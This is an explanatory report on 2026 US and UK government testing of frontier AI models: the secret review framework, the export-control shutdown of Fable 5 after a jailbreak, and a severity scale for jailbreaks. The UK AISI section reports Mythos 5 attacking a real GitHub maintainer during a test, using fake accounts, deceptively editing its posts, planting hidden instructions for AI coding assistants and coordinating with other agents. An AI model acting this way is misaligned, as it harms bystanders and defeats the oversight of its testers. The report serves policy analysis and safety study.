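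On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It requests the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing partners and the legal basis for the programme, but not the classified benchmark. It argues that the information would be out of date within weeks, because each new model goes through the process as soon as it is ready.

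After releasing the heavily blacked-out pages in September, the government went further on 30 October and withheld every one of the 30 records that a further search had found. It did have to supply an index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what is on it:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
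| A draft of the executive order, with discussion of the legal authority for it | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The list shows that officials were discussing their legal authority with the Justice Department's lawyers at a late stage, since the draft dates from three days after the cancelled signing. They began clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The document setting out the government's procedure for the world's most capable models was only seven pages long.

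The government's legal grounds are hard to reconcile with what officials said in August, unless somebody classified the framework after that month's briefing, or classified parts of it. One of the exemptions the government claimed covers only information that officials have properly classified, and the government warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter in the case documents it had reviewed by 6 November, and the framework was still secret then.

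### One agency and one kind of risk

The NSA's dual role is the most obvious weakness in the scheme. Its director helps design the benchmark, has the final say on which models cross the threshold and leads an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The NSA may therefore have a powerful hacking tool for up to a month before the organisations that need to defend themselves get it. The order requires rules on how the government uses a model, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rules stop the agency from using what it learns for its own attacks.

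There are still good reasons to involve the NSA, as its specialists showed when they helped test o1. The director must also consult other officials, but they all work for the same president and none of them has a vote. If a second body, such as CAISI, checked the threshold or heard objections, the government could keep the NSA's expertise without letting its director make the rule and apply it alone.

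The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at hacking. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports criticism that the framework, as far as leaks reveal it, leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety. CAISI's separate agreements reduce this gap, because its mandate includes biological and chemical weapons. But they do not include a 30-day window or a group of trusted partners, and neither arrangement clearly covers loss of control.

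The order's narrow focus is easier to defend as a place to start than as a permanent limit. Hacking was the danger with the clearest test results in 2026. Early access also helps against hacking, but it may not help in the same way against biological weapons, since a bank can repair its software within weeks but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly.

The treatment of open models, for which testing before release matters most, is harder to justify. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release their code. People familiar with the vetting plans told Politico that the plans would cover only American developers' top products, as Semafor's *View* noted. Officials discussed open models at the August briefing, but without the text it is unclear what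 they decided.

### Which parts need to be secret

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, made the fuller case. De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepted that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release and keep some technical details classified. But a developer should be able to find out:

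- what makes a model covered
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- how officials choose the organisations with early access, of which there were already about 100
- how to challenge a decision
- what the public will learn, and when

De Mooy's answer to the first question came from export controls. For decades, the American government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as key lengths and processor speeds, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish a simple measure for AI so that developers know when to expect a review, with the classified test as the second stage. For hacking, the measure might resemble AISI's published result that a model can take over a 32-step network without help. De Mooy also wanted restrictions on a model to end automatically when the time limit expired, unless officials named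 a law that allowed them to restrict it further.

Secrecy also favours companies that are already large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that was not at the August briefing cannot plan for rules it hasn't seen. It also cannot tell whether a competitor's customers received a new model early because their defences mattered or because they had good connections in Washington.

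On the other side, Semafor's columnist argued that the review's real use was to give the government a head start on new tools for attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The columnist also argued that nobody yet knew how to certify a model as safe, so the secrecy was not hiding a reliable safety test. That may well be right, but it makes the review less valuable to the public, because companies could tell customers that a model had passed a government examination whose main purpose was to inform the examiners.

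The case for keeping the test itself secret is strong. Developers could train models on the questions, and a detailed list of the NSA's hacking tasks might reveal what the agency knows about other countries' systems. The argument for withholding the partners' names is also reasonable, since a hospital or utility known to hold an unreleased hacking model would attract thieves. The government, however, said it withheld the names because they came from companies' confidential customer lists.

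The government could publish the framework's procedural rules, such as how many days a review lasts and who hears an appeal, along with annual totals for its reviews, including the number of models reviewed. None of this would help an attacker or reveal any test questions.

The need for speed justifies informal reviews better than it justifies secret ones. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose a rule on regular reporting. When officials worked informally with OpenAI in the summer of 2026, selected organisations had GPT-5.6 for about two weeks before its full release. By AISI's measurements, models were improving at hacking so quickly that a threshold that took a year to write would be out of date by the time it was published. Officials could still publish a short framework on the day they finished it and revise it whenever the models changed.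 Companies would then at least know which version applied to them, and Congress could examine it before deciding whether to make the review compulsory, as a bill from Senator Mark Warner would.

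## The withdrawal of Fable 5 after government testing (June and July 2026)

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made government review of powerful models voluntary, Anthropic released two such models. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make the company withdraw both.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

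Government testers in both countries had examined Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, AISI and several private organisations had by then together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. However, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic's model card, cited in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had also told the government about the release date several times and that officials did not object.

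Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5. They found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

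Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties.

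The letter did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the ban also covered its own foreign employees. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. When Amodei phoned Lutnick to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

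### Eighteen days of controls

Trump had directed Lutnick to act, and several agencies joined the talks that followed. According to Quartz (2026), Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, negotiated for the government on the first weekend.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13–14 June | Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief; senior technical staff travelled to Washington |
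| 16 June | The first talks ended without agreement |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive |
| 26 June | Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 stayed off |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models |
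| 1 July | Fable 5 returned for users worldwide |

Anthropic went to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the company's changes weren't good enough, and that it then made further changes. The heads of the various agencies then approved the result one by one. CAISI has no legal power over any developer, but during those weeks a model could not return to the market until CAISI was satisfied with its safeguards.

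### An export law applied to a website

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

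Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a chip company shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas, for example, the law counts that as an export to China. But people who use Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers, without ever seeing the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential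 access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

Commerce could plausibly reply that access to a model can eventually transfer some of its technology, because a competitor can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggested, that some answers might themselves count as controlled information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

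Officials used export law because the voluntary system gave them no way to stop a model. Trump's June order had ruled out compulsory licences, and its review procedure was not due until August. Export law was binding and quick to apply, and Lutnick could use it without the consent of other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

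The law also has a different purpose, which is to keep American technology from foreign adversaries. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter did not bar Americans from using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans without fixing the weakness.

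### What Amazon found

The government and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about what capabilities this had exposed. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

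Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious than Anthropic did. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the administration's "AI czar", said it made it possible to operate a cyberweapon. Administration officials cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address the officials' concern, because no weaker model has those abilities.

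Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the report showed ordinary defensive work on code with flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. She also thought that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at repairing software. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience of export controls on hacking tools, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the report. More than 100 specialists signed an open letter against the controls. By her account, her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures are better evidence of such models' value to defenders than of what Amazon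 found.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's position on the Amazon report. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and officials have published nothing comparable. Officials may have had stronger evidence from the other five companies, whose findings remain private.

Anthropic trained a new filter anyway. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and the company said that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that method, not variants of it. The new filter also makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Its filters already stopped many requests that were probably innocent, because the company had deliberately set a wide safety margin. When the filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the weaker models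 that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so some users may still get much the same help. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's view, and it is somewhat at odds with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes. CAISI could, however, have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this flaw fixed.

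### The government's case against Anthropic

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials and from Sacks. Sacks said in posts that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that Commerce then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sources close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

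Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear Fable 5's release would be the order's first test case. According to The Decoder, the complaint was that Anthropic had gone ahead without waiting for the clearinghouse the order called for. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

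The charge that Anthropic breached the order is weak. The clearinghouse had not yet opened and was not meant to approve models, and the order let the developer choose the release date. Anthropic may still have broken a private understanding, but nobody has published the messages that would settle what officials approved.

Kessler's testimony is the fullest account on the record. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, but told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Lutnick sent his letter less than a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention, but did not say whether those tests were finished before the letter was sent.

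Officials were also worried about Chinese access, a concern unrelated to Amazon. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get the earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Anthropic cut the company off when asked, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The concern about Chinese access explains the choice of export control law better than the jailbreak does. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

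### Scoring a jailbreak

There was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft "cyber jailbreak severity" (CJS) scale that it was developing with Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it.

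The right-hand column applies the questions to Amazon's finding.

| Part of the score | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None on Anthropic's evidence; very large if it opened Mythos's full abilities |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but Anthropic considered it narrow |
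| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns it into a real attack | Needed several manual steps, according to Moussouris |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn it | Few people knew of it on 11 June; Anthropic outlined it publicly the next day |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest category. On Anthropic's evidence, the government recalled a product used by a vast number of people over a finding in that category. By the officials' account, the jailbreak would score near the maximum for capability gain and could be rated among the most serious levels. Almost the whole dispute depends on the capability gain score, which testers can check by giving the same tasks to other models.

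A weakness of the scale itself is that it compares a jailbreak with whatever tools exist at the time. If one developer releases a strong model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of everyone else's models are then rated less serious. This is reasonable for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but if a government relied on the scale alone, overall risk could rise without any incident being rated serious. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a measure that rates this episode at zero, though it called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism.

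### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a 26 June letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He kept the right to change the licence rules or the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised.

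Anthropic's own announcement contains four commitments:

- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its engineers will work alongside the testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and let the government test the new safeguards.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
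- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this was already happening under the agreement with CAISI. The promise to report jailbreaks is the most useful addition, because officials would hear of the next one from the developer rather than from an investor on an unrelated call. But Anthropic did not promise a minimum testing period or agree to wait for approval. It also made these promises while Commerce was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market, so they were voluntary mainly in the legal sense.

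When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

### Was the order justified?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would "halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied across the industry. This is hard to dispute, since AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Officials answered that they were not applying the standard to everyone, because other models were less capable than Mythos. That position is coherent, but it justifies a recall only if the jailbreak releases Mythos-level abilities, and the government has published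 no evidence that this one did.

It had not published any standard either. The four House members asked Lutnick which criteria he had used, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence, and what it would take to lift the restriction (full list in Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A developer cannot test for that in advance.

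Some critics suspected that the new controls were revenge on Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had recently helped to repair relations with the company, and the government was also holding up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable. These facts make a simple vendetta unlikely. Officials' comments to reporters suggest instead that they were angry about how Anthropic had spoken to them. One person familiar with their thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to an "attitude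 fix".

There is still a serious case for acting quickly. A government that hears from a major cloud company that a public model may be a working cyberweapon cannot wait weeks for certainty. Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, so a suspension was reversible, while an attack on a bank or a power grid might not have been. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, argues that export-control law has always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of item it exists to govern. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the order was about as stupid as it could have been, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

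That argument supports a suspension of a few days, but it is much weaker for one of eighteen days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could do the same things, and government testers could have checked this on models they already had. Meanwhile, companies that had been using Mythos 5 to find their own flaws lost access for two weeks, while attackers using open-weight models were unaffected. The suspension may also discourage future warnings. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and the next researcher who finds a flaw may hesitate to report it if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown.

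Outside analysts mostly wanted the government to keep the power to intervene, but under clear rules. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry, judge how serious it is and choose a response in proportion to the danger, ranging from a repair to identity checks for users to a full shutdown. Trying the attack on other models would have addressed the main factual question in June. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined procedure if Washington is to switch models off. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warned that no developer can meet a standard of perfect jailbreak resistance, and preferred layers of protection that make misuse harder. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce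 Department, was more pessimistic in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. In Reinsch's experience, strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' technology, loose controls let technology leak to adversaries, and no technical repair lasts.

*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Amodei himself called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party two days before the order. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government used this power in June 2026 without those protections.

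## Britain's institute: a test that reached a real project, and access withheld (July to October 2026)

The American export controls on Claude Mythos 5 ended on 30 June 2026. Within a month, the model attacked a real, unrelated software project while Britain's AISI was testing its hacking skills. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The attack raised doubts about how safely AISI ran its tests, and the reported request raised doubts about whether it would have the best models to test.

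### A hacking test with internet access

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare one of its cyber ranges (simulated networks) with a new one, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Each model had to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data on the network. AISI kept the models on isolated virtual machines but gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' filters against hacking were off.

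Between 25 and 28 July, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, the intended methods failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 then detected that a machine on the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and wrongly treated a stranger's project there as part of the exercise. The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants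 that might read them. The maintainer refused the code, and the run ended when its time ran out.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts that the first agent had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the nine bad runs out of 43 are a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this without such help.

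AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases alert people, not any technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it.

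AISI accepted part of the blame. In a number of runs it had misconfigured the instructions, which led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training did not need that instruction. These mistakes do not fully explain the behavior, since in some runs Mythos 5 targeted outsiders even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly.

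### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Both were about alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The central question was whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about who was real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary. AISI staff edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which the model had used in its notes to wrongly describe real people as part of the simulation. Then they added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating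 that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

From each version, staff either let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 trials. When staff also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 (12%), though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

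Mythos 5 could therefore do the wrong thing even though it usually answered correctly about the maintainer. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between answer and action when AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap, so the result depends partly on the question's wording.

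Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it interpreted evidence to favour the conclusion that suited its task. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. AISI listed 15 bad arguments like this, all supporting the conclusion that the target was fake. This is suggestive, but the graders knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice weak arguments for that conclusion. The better evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability cannot explain them.

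In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that adding an explicit warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack began cut the figure to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic called this "momentum", because the model's progress notes made the plan look as if someone had already checked it.

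AISI's 16 clarifications probably did so little because they came when the model was about to submit the code. Testers should state the limits at the start and have some way to stop a run from outside, because a correction halfway through may not work.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

AISI then tested whether the July attack was a one-off. It generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

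| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
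| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates come from scenarios that AISI designed to tempt a model, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it saw practical difficulties, which a more capable successor might overcome.

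Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and AISI could not tell why. The newer models' outputs also mentioned a suspected alignment test much more often than those of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of runs it described the results it was getting as fabricated. AISI still advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, as Mythos 5 wrongly did in July.

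Bad reasoning also makes models harder to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite another incident, in which Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Kumari reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI test. That is reassuring for users of those models, but testers work with such safeguards switched off.

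### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, as it explained in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the repairs. AISI had promised three changes in August and said in October that it had made them:

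- tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify and no longer grant by default
- monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope
- a review of how it designs tests, including checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route

AISI also searched its old records for similar behaviour it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

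Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic first responded by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. That response emphasised the test, but in October Anthropic criticised its own model much more harshly, describing the fake accounts as a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal evaluations. In September, after analysing a separate case in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, the company had said it would do more training to address the model's willingness to proceed despite evidence of real consequences.

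Anthropic and AISI shared their findings while they worked, and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. So both main accounts of the incident come from organisations that had contributed to it. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, the non-profit testing group, for an independent review.

### What a tester owes to outsiders

The maintainer never agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI did not intend to involve outsiders, so whether it was at fault depends mainly on whether it should have foreseen the risk.

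AISI argues that real attackers have the internet, and that a test without it would underestimate what a model can do. It also said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The first point justifies letting a model download tools, which AISI could have allowed through a list of approved sites. It is a much weaker reason for letting a model with its safeguards off post on any website or write to strangers.

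The second point is even weaker. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to apply them. In the spring it had shown that an earlier Mythos model could take over a simulated company network. On 21 July, four days before the first of the Mythos 5 actions, OpenAI disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared with its own. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

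AISI handled the aftermath better. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, got in touch with others affected, and published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. Telling people matters because victims often don't notice. When Anthropic checked its past evaluations, it found three cases where models had reached real systems, and two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had detected nothing, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

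The same commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a record of the configuration that ran, who approved it and what changed, so that an evaluator who later finds a fault can identify the tests it affected. The commentary is about customers who buy tests, but bystanders need this protection more, because they have no contract with the tester and usually don't know a test is taking place.

The Record, a cyber-security news site, noted that the incidents of that summer had raised questions about liability. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to the project's users, they would have suffered the damage from a risk that AISI chose to take for the public's benefit. A government that takes such risks should say before the test that it will pay for any damage.

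NIST, the NSA and CISA issued official guidance on incident practices in October, too late to help AISI that summer. Others wanted binding arrangements. Kumari reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for common containment standards, independent oversight, a registry of serious incidents, and for developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first. After a contractor's mistake let one of its models alter a real website's database, Meta promised to have someone independent verify that its test environments were isolated. AISI could adopt the same rule, since an outside check of the July set-up might well have questioned the open internet access.

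### The reported request from Washington

Anthropic did not give AISI its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. De Zoete added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

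On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

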